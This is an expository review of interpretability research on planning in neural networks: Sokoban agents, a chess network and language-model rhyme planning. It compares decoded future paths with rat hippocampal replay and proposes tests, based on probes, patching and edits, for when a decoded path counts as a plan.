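Some artificial neural networks learn by trial and error to solve mazes and puzzles, and their internal activity contains information about where they will go next. Researchers can record every unit in such a network, whereas the recordings described so far cover at most a few hundred cells of a rat's hippocampus. They can also run the network again from exactly the same state, as Jensen and colleagues did with their recurrent model of replay, but a rat that returns to a junction has always had at least one more trial. Most importantly, they can edit the activity that represents one path without changing the rest. No one has yet done the equivalent in a rat, which would be to replace one replayed path with another when the rat is about to choose.

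### Reading a future move and testing its use

To read future moves, researchers run the network many times and save its activations at each step, together with what it did afterwards. They then train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the later behaviour from the saved activations. If $g$ is the list of activations, a linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ the score

$$\ell_k=w_k^{T}g$$

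where $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, and picks the answer with the highest score. Unlike with replay, researchers can check the decoded result against what the network goes on to do.

A probe might succeed by computing the answer itself from information about the present. Researchers reduce this risk by keeping the probe simple and comparing it with a baseline probe that receives only the network's input. But even a large advantage over the baseline shows only that the activations contain the information. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change the activations and check whether behaviour changes to match. They can add $w_k$ to the activations, set some activations to zero, or copy in activations from a run with a different input (activation patching).

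A probe may decode a target, such as the location of a reward, without decoding a way to get there. If it does decode a route, the route may be only a forecast of the network's own actions. To show that the network chooses among alternatives, researchers need evidence that it represents more than one option and that some process selects between them.

### Routes in a Sokoban agent

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned from rewards alone, without a built-in world model or search procedure. Its network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of an eight-by-eight board. Before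 each move, the network updates all three layers three times, in steps called ticks. The trained agent solved 97.3% of new levels.

For every square, the researchers probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The smallest probes used only the 32 activations for the square itself, so they had only 32 × 5 = 160 weights. Larger probes also used the activations for the eight surrounding squares.

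"Never" is the right answer for most squares, so a probe that always gave it would look accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of a probe's "up" answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of true "ups" that it finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Averaged over the five answers, the smallest probes scored about 0.93 for box pushes in the middle layer, compared with 0.25 for the baseline. With the surrounding squares included, the probes scored 0.95 and the baseline 0.52. For the agent's own steps, the smallest probes scored 0.85 in the last layer, compared with 0.23 for the baseline.

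These baselines are rather weak because they received the same small patch of the board as the probes, and one square of a Sokoban board isn't enough to tell which way a box will leave it. The comparison therefore shows that the network has combined information from across the board, but not that it uses this information to choose its moves.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network represents its plan as a list of actions, one for each future step. Probes for these actions beat their baseline only modestly, even with 10,240 weights. The network seems instead to represent its plan as a map of arrows showing what will happen at each square, and the whole map is present at once, unlike a replayed path.

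### How the decoded plan develops

Bush and colleagues decoded the map after each tick to see how it formed. Arrows appeared next to boxes and targets, then extended until they met. If two boxes had routes to the same target, one route sometimes switched to another target. When the experimenters added a wall partway through a level, the decoded route could bend around it, much as replay did in the maze with changing barriers. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the route changed in three of the five published examples. They chose these examples for illustration, so the examples don't show how often such changes happen.

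The effect of extra computation is better evidence of planning. The experimenters made the agent stay still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave the network 15 ticks before its first move. Over these ticks, the decoded map predicted more accurately what the agent went on to do.

They also built levels with a target at the entrance to a corridor, a box beside that target, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. With a corridor two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without waiting. To solve that many, it had to wait two steps with corridors of ten squares and three steps with corridors of 14, as expected if the agent had to search back from the far end.

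In the examples with the longest corridors, the decoded path first led straight into the nearby box, which is the mistake the agent makes when it doesn't wait. During the extra ticks, another path extended backward from the far end of the corridor. When it reached the entrance, the agent's planned first move changed, and the agent solved the level. As with rats, errors are especially informative, and here the probe predicted the agent's error before the agent made it.

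### Edits that redirect the agent

To test whether the map affects behaviour, Bush and colleagues used 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the short one. The experimenters edited the activations $g_{x,y}$ for individual squares by adding the probe's weights for a particular answer:

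$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w_k$$

At every step, they added the "never" vector to the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route until the agent had made that move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates.

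| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, although their success varied greatly between vectors. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the short route in any way. The edits with probe weights still did much better, particularly in the last layer. These edits worked less often when the experimenters left out "never", and the drop was larger for the agent's path than for the box's route. So the agent usually followed the edited map, but a single arrow towards the long path often failed to redirect it.

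Another experiment makes it less likely that the edits simply acted as commands to move. On 200 levels with a blocked-corridor trap, the agent failed every time unless it had extra steps. The experimenters added an arrow at the corridor entrance to represent the agent later stepping into the corridor. Although the arrow didn't specify what to do with the box, the agent often pushed the box out of the way first and then solved the level, especially after edits to the second layer.

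The route decoded from the Sokoban agent's network predicts the agent's actions and helps determine them. The evidence also suggests that the network considers alternatives, but researchers had to examine the connections between units to show how it selects one.

### A circuit that extends and prunes paths

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyses another network with the same three-layer design. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one activation per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that many each represent movement in a single direction. If a "push right" channel is active at a square, a box on that square will go right. The researchers could therefore read much of the plan without a probe.

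Researchers identified 59 "path channels", including some that combine several directions. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

The connections between channels show how a route grows. In a much simplified form, the new activation of the "push right" channel at position $x$ in a row is

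$$r_{\text{new}}(x)=F\big(a\,r(x-1)+b\,r(x+1)-c\,d(x)-s(x)\big)$$

Here $F$ is an increasing function, $d(x)$ is the activity of the other directions at the same square, and $s(x)$ is a stop signal from walls and other boundaries. The term with $a$ extends a route forwards from a box, and the term with $b$ extends one backwards from a target. Other connections let the route turn a corner, but they are weaker, so routes tend to continue straight.

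The same connections can undo a planned route. If the route runs into a wall, $s$ makes the activation there negative. The negative value spreads back along the route one square at a time and weakens it, so an alternative can grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in cases where a planned route had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. Making the negative value positive prevented the weakening in 85% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 49% in the channels for moves in the next ten steps or so, where other mechanisms can also suppress a route.

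The term with $c$ makes directions compete. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence that the network chooses between routes, but it doesn't seem to compare their lengths. It normally picks the shorter route because that one connects first.

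To test whether the network calculates distances, Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly completed routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were two squares from completion, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route was three squares from completion and the shorter one was two, it chose the shorter one. An observer who had seen only ordinary levels might reasonably have concluded that the network calculates distances.

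Taufeeque and colleagues argue that activity found by probes predicts behaviour but doesn't necessarily cause it, because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits to the channels for the agent's movement changed its next action in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for edits based on a probe. For box movements, the figures were 86% and 83%, a difference within the margin of error. Probe weights also worked well in Bush and colleagues' specially built levels, so the problem varies with the variable and the test.

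Even with every unit recorded, Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they don't know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. They found similar channels and connections in four more networks trained separately, so the mechanism is not specific to one training run.

This kind of planning may depend on the game and the design of the network, whose layers match the layout of the board. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of it in a network without recurrent connections, which seemed to refine the plan from layer to layer. In a simplified Pac-Man game, however, they found little evidence that the network represented the agent's whole future path. After trying other variables, they could decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They have not reported editing that activity, so the Pac-Man result shows only a short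 forecast.

### Targets in mazes and moves in chess

An earlier experiment identified a network's target but did not show a route to it. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that steers through mazes towards a piece of cheese. Some of its channels track where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from mazes where the cheese was in a different place. If the channels direct the network to a target, it should then head for that place instead.

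When the replacement activity came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, however, the network mostly went to the top right, where the goal had been in the past. The target signal therefore competes with a learned preference for an old goal location. An old goal also kept some influence in the eight-arm maze, but it affected the rats' replay and not their choices.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, analysed Leela, a strong chess program whose network can suggest a move without an external search. They selected tactical puzzles that the network solves, that have one best sequence of moves, and that are hard to judge without looking ahead. They used activation patching to find which squares mattered to the network's output. Activations at the squares that pieces would move to later in the sequence had unusually large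 effects on the network's choice of first move.

Jenner and colleagues found evidence that the network represents a route through future positions and that this route affects its next action, which makes it more than a forecast. But they followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They also used puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely, so the results can't show how much the network relies on it in ordinary positions.

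*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences, in ways that depend heavily on the position. This brings the evidence closer to showing a choice among alternatives, but a network could consider several sequences without selecting the best one.

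*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, whose solution the network seems to find and then abandon. The researchers repeated the earlier tests to see whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. They attribute the errors to learned priors (general preferences about moves) that override look-ahead. A network can therefore represent a good continuation, use it in its calculations and still play something else. Replay could likewise contribute to a rat's decision without matching its next turn.

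### Planned rhymes in language models

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so they could choose each one without preparing for what comes later. Rhyme is a convenient test because the last word of a line limits what can sensibly come before it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to complete a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, they found activity representing words that could end it, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When they suppressed that activity, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. When they inserted activity for another word, it wrote a line that led up to that word.

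The edits show that the model had a target and that the target influenced the words before it. They don't show that the model had computed the whole line in advance, so they are weaker evidence of a route than the Sokoban map. The presence of several candidate words suggests that the model chooses among them, but doesn't show how.

Lindsey and colleagues found these representations using a cross-layer transcoder, which replaces parts of the network and breaks their activity into features that people can label. The explanation depends on how well the transcoder matches the parts it replaces. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes the work as qualitative, and Taufeeque and colleagues point out that its explanations apply only to the particular prompts studied.

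Two studies from 2026 tested many more models, with different results. *What’s the plan?* covered 23 openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers used 1,050 lines from ten rhyme families and 500 questions with 20 intended answers. In the questions, they looked for signs that the model had already chosen a noun when it wrote the word before it, such as "an" in preparation for "elephant". To steer a model from answer A to answer B, they added the difference between its average activations in the two cases:

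$$h'=h+\alpha(\bar h_B-\bar h_A)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. This kind of steering changed both the final word and the words leading up to it across the models.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested rhyming couplets in three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, at more than ten sizes. Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the boundary between the two lines, and they did so better in larger models of all three families. But activation patching showed that only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model relied on that information. In this model, the main influence on the rhyme shifted from the first line's rhyme word to the line boundary at around layer 30. In the other models, activity at the boundary predicted the rhyme but did not drive it.

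The two results can both be right. Steering shows that a model responds to a signal placed in its activations, while patching can test whether the model normally relies on the signal already there. A model might choose its rhyme by looking back at the first line and still respond to a strong artificial signal at the boundary. Similarly, a rat might follow a path that an experimenter inserted into its hippocampus even if its own replays have no influence on where it normally turns.

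## When a decoded future path counts as a plan

If a language model always printed 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could easily predict many of its future tokens, but the model wouldn't need a plan to produce them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses this example to argue that decoding the future isn't enough to show planning. Hippocampal replay raises the same problem, and the disputes about replay suggest seven tests for an artificial agent whose future path a probe can decode.

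### Better decoding than the controls

The network's activations should predict the agent's route better than simpler information does. To test this, researchers can train one probe on the activations and control probes on the current input, the agent's past moves and how often each place has given a reward, then compare them on new mazes. If a control probe predicts the route equally well, the decoded path may reflect only habit or a record of rewarded places. The reward control matters because replay in Zhou and colleagues' model favours rewarded places without using any values.

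Because a flexible probe might work out the route itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed also training the probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes in essence as

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{score on the real task}-\text{score on the control task}$$

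A probe that scores 90% on routes and 70% on random labels is less convincing than one that scores 85% and 20%.

A decoder that predicts one move at a time and is given its own earlier predictions may continue the path in an obvious way. The decoder in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this by predicting the whole plan at once. A decoder should also predict several steps, because activity that predicts only the next action could be a command to move. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes this requirement in its checklist for planning in game-playing agents.

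*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* used a weaker network as a further control, discarding every puzzle that network could solve. This removed many positions where simple rules of thumb are enough. In the remaining puzzles, a probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

### A path that precedes the commitment

A probe might detect a decision that the agent has already made. The path should therefore appear before the agent commits to a choice, and it should predict that choice even when the agent's past rewards and current goal favor different ones. For example, researchers could put the reward in the left arm for 50 trials, then show the agent the reward in the right arm and decode the path before it moves. A path based only on memory of past rewards would lead to the left arm instead of the current goal.

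This test matters because replay in the eight-arm maze still favoured the old goal after rats had stopped going to it. Researchers can get a false positive if they pool trials where the goal and the history differ with trials where they agree, or if the agent commits to a choice earlier than they think.

In language models, the test for planning depends on when a future word begins to affect the output. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) count a feature as evidence of planning only if it represents a later word and suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between and removes the later word. They gave the model Gemma-2-2B the line ending in "grab it" that Anthropic had used with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma rhymed it with "habit", but its features for that word affected the output only at the last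 token, which the researchers call improvisation.

A path can also influence a decision without determining it, as in the "forgotten" chess puzzles. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that in 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the right move than after the move it played. When the researchers steered the network away from its preference for safe moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. When an agent considers a path and rejects it, as a rat may do when it replays a path to a shock zone, researchers should test whether the path changes the choice rather than whether the agent follows it.

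### New barriers and new goals

Researchers can also block the decoded path or move the goal before the agent takes a step, keeping the probe's weights fixed. If the agent is planning with a world model, the decoded path should change as soon as the agent can detect the new layout. A stored run would still lead to the old goal or through the barrier.

Replay bends around new barriers, but the rats that Widloski and Foster studied could explore each layout while the experimenters recorded replay, and exploration alone could make replay look like planning. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* points out that many models of replay strongly link place cells on opposite sides of a thin wall. If exploration weakens those links, replay will avoid the wall whether or not the animal has a goal. The best evidence of planning would therefore be the first path decoded after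 a barrier changes and before the animal explores the new layout. That path should lead to the goal as well as avoid the barrier.

### The outcome's current worth

A path to a goal should also change when the outcome becomes worthless. Checking for this change distinguishes a goal from a reward memory or a stored value. In a maze with two outcomes in different places, researchers make one worthless without letting the agent visit it again, then decode the path on the next trial. The path should now lead to the other outcome.

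In the T-maze with food and water, replay favoured the less wanted outcome even before the first run of the day, so the rats' behaviour on that day's runs cannot explain the bias.

Increasing a reward is a weaker test because the animal usually has to experience the larger reward first, so surprise or a stronger memory could explain a change in replay.

This test works on an artificial agent only if the agent receives information about an outcome's current value, such as a number in its input. If the reward stayed the same throughout training and the weights are then frozen, a later change in the reward won't affect the agent's behaviour unless the agent can observe it.

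### Editing the path

Even a path that passes all these tests could be a by-product that doesn't affect what the agent does. To check, researchers should edit the activations to represent another path and test whether the agent follows that path more often than it does after edits of equal size in random directions. Suppressing ripples in rats cannot answer this question because it affects all paths alike.

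An edit can succeed for the wrong reason if it acts as a command to turn, or if it disrupts the usual route so that the agent takes the only other one. A strong edit can also push the network into a state that never normally occurs. Nainani and colleagues label cases "can't say" if suppressing a feature produces nonsense, or if the supposedly planned word already appears in the prompt.

Editing a later part of the path helps to rule out the possibility that the path is a command to move. If the agent is planning, its earlier steps should change to prepare for the new ending. Hanna and Ameisen call this backward planning. For example, a language model that is about to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". When they strengthened the features for such planned words, models that had wrongly chosen "a" became more likely to choose "an". The effect was much weaker when they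 froze the other features, so a direct link from "accountant" to "an" could not explain most of the effect.

### Removing the path

If the agent uses the path to look ahead, erasing it should impair performance more on tasks that need foresight than on routine ones. The idea for this test comes from ripple suppression on the W-track, which caused rats to make more errors on outbound trials but left their learning of inbound trials normal. Removing the path tests whether the agent normally relies on it, which editing the path does not.

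Tasks that need foresight often have more steps, so general damage from erasing activity can look like a loss of planning. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and general damage lowers this to 95%. Success on a one-step task falls by only 3 points, but success on a ten-step task falls from 82% to 60%. To avoid this false positive, researchers need to include routine tasks of the same length, and they should also test the effect of erasing an equal amount of unrelated activity.

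Hanna and Ameisen found the expected pattern in short phrases. Erasing the features for planned words made models worse at choosing "an" but barely affected "a", the more common article, which the models tended to choose by default. In a chess model, removing a single number that controls how much information passes from the square of a later move to the square of the next one reduced the odds of the correct move in some puzzles. In more than 10% of puzzles, the reduction was large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 numbers in the same part of the network had much less effect.

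*Solving the detour problem in navigation* reports a similar pattern in rats with hippocampal lesions that had learned an environment two weeks before surgery. When a barrier later blocked their route, healthy rats readily switched to the next best one, but the lesioned rats often made errors for many days. They still moved purposefully towards the goal, and they did much better than lesioned rats that had never seen the environment before surgery. But the lesions removed much more than replay, so this experiment doesn't show that replay was necessary for the detours.

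Erasing a plan may not change behavior if the agent has other copies of it. Bush and colleagues could decode the Sokoban agent's plan about equally well from all three layers, so erasing it from one layer might leave two usable copies. A network can also rebuild the path from its input at the next step. In rats, suppressing ripples does not remove the replays that occur without ripples. If behavior doesn't change, that is therefore weak evidence against a plan unless the researchers remove every copy and prevent the agent from rebuilding it.

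### Comparing alternatives

To count as deliberating, an agent should represent at least two options and choose between them according to how good they are. Researchers can give it two routes, make one longer or less rewarding, and decode its representations of both before it chooses. They can then block the interaction between the two representations to see whether the agent still settles on one route. These tests would rule out an agent that retrieves a single route, or one that represents both without comparing them.

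Theta sweeps motivate the test because they alternate between the arms at a junction. But they also alternate where there is nothing to choose, so alternation alone can produce a false positive. Averaging across trials can too. If the agent represents only the left route on half the trials and only the right route on the other half, the average will contain both.

An agent that follows a cached plan, one it made earlier and stored, may fail this test. It may have compared two routes an hour ago and kept only the better one, so only one path remains to decode when it reaches the junction. Researchers would have to look for evidence of the comparison from when the agent made the plan. A cached plan can still guide the agent's actions, and the agent should drop or revise it if it learns that a barrier blocks the route or that the outcome is worthless.

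### Necessary and supporting tests

Researchers need evidence from five tests to show that an agent uses a decoded path to plan its way to a current goal. The path must outperform the controls, appear before the agent commits to a choice, change when the layout or goal changes, and change with the value of the outcome. Editing the path must also change where the agent goes. Removing the path is a supporting test because redundancy can hide the effect. Evidence that the agent compares alternatives is necessary only for a claim that it deliberates.

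Some definitions of planning require less. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. An agent could do all three and still always head for the same place, regardless of that place's current value.

### An invented maze

Suppose, in an invented example, that a network controls an agent running through a maze to a reward. Before the first move, a probe of the network's activations predicts the agent's route correctly on 90% of trials, and a control that uses only the network's input does so on 86%. The activations add just 4 points because the agent usually takes a route that is predictable from the input. With 100 trials, this difference would be smaller than its standard error if we treat the two scores as independent.

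The researchers then move a barrier and test both again without retraining. The probe scores 82% and the control 45%, so the gap grows to 37 points. The control's score is what we would expect if it kept predicting the usual routes and the barrier blocked 48% of them, since 0.52 × 0.86 ≈ 0.45. If the probe is still right 90% of the time when the usual route is open, its accuracy when that route is blocked is

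$$\frac{0.82-0.52\times0.90}{0.48}\approx0.73$$

The activations therefore seem to contain the new route, whereas the control has learned only the old ones. But the new route also follows from the new input, so a control trained on many barrier layouts might predict it too. The result doesn't yet show that the network uses the route.

Finally, the researchers edit the activations to represent a different path. The agent follows that path on 70% of runs, compared with 8% after edits of equal size in random directions. This difference shows that the content of the edit matters, not just its size. Random directions are a fairly easy control, though, because many may affect nothing the network uses. A stricter control would insert a third path, which the agent should then follow. On the 30% of runs where the edit failed, another copy of the original route may have survived, or the edit may have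 been too weak.

The agent might be heading for the reward or for the corner where the reward has always been. These numbers can't distinguish the two goals, because both predict the same routes, detour and response to the edit. The researchers would have to move the reward to tell them apart, and then make the reward worthless to find out whether the agent is pursuing it as a current goal. They would also need a separate test to show that the agent compares routes.

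### The tests applied to rats and networks

In the table, "mixed" means that results conflict or that experiments covered only part of the test.

| Test | Rat replay | Theta sweeps | Sokoban agent | Chess network | Cheese-maze network | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the controls | Mixed | Mixed | Passed | Passed | Untested | Mixed |
| Precedes commitment, predicts choice in conflicts | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
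| Changes at once with barrier or goal | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Untested | Mixed | Untested |
| Tracks current worth | Failed | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Editing redirects action | Untested | Untested | Passed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Removal harms foresight more | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Passed |
| Compares alternatives | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Untested | Mixed |

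The only failure comes from one experiment with four rats. It counts against the idea that replay leads to the current goal, but replay might still help a rat consider an option it then rejects. Igata, Ikegaya and Sasaki report in a preprint that theta sequences increased when rats changed their strategy in response to a new, important location. This links the sequences to learning about a change but doesn't show that they immediately switch direction toward the new location.

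The Sokoban agent provides the best evidence that a decoded route guides action. Its training history is also consistent with planning. Bush and colleagues tested saved versions of the network from the first 50 million steps of training and found that the better a probe could decode the plan, the more the agent benefited from extra time to think. The evidence that the agent compares alternatives is mixed. Routes compete, but the network tends to choose whichever connects first rather than comparing their lengths. The evidence on removal is also mixed, because the researchers did not compare its effects on routine levels with its effects on levels that need foresight.

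For chess, patching shows that the network's representations of future moves affect its choice, and Cruz found that it considers several sequences. But these experiments did not steer the network to a new sequence or show how it selects one. The language models passed the removal test only on short phrases. When Hanna and Ameisen's models completed couplets, they often identified a rhyme early, but even the large models seldom used it to plan the rest of the line.

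### Where the comparison breaks down

The networks were trained on objectives narrower than a rat's. A rat's goals change with hunger, thirst and danger, and its hippocampus also has to store memories, so replay can be useful without affecting the next choice. The Sokoban agent learned from a single fixed set of rewards, but its plan doesn't fully match that objective. It lost 0.1 points for each step in training, yet Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity in its path channels does not reflect route length.

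The chess network learned partly by imitating an external search program. For each position, its training target was the share of the search devoted to each move. Its look-ahead may therefore be a compressed form of that search, whereas rats have no such program to imitate. Language models learn to predict text, so they might encode information about a later word because it helps them predict the current one.

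Timing also differs between these systems. A replayed path unfolds place by place, whereas the Sokoban agent refines its whole route at every tick. The chess network makes one pass through 15 layers, so "before commitment" there means in an earlier layer. Commitment can come very late, as 63.4% of the puzzles that the network solved and then got wrong were still solved just before its final processing step. A new barrier can appear in a network's next input, but a rat has to see or touch it and may need to explore around it.

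The networks in these experiments also have no rest periods after a task in which replay could consolidate a memory or update a value, because researchers test them with fixed weights. A program like Dyna, which can learn offline from replayed experience, would be a closer comparison. Researchers could edit what such a program replays between tasks and measure its later choices. Rat replay could contribute to planning through this kind of offline learning even if it failed every test at the moment of choice.
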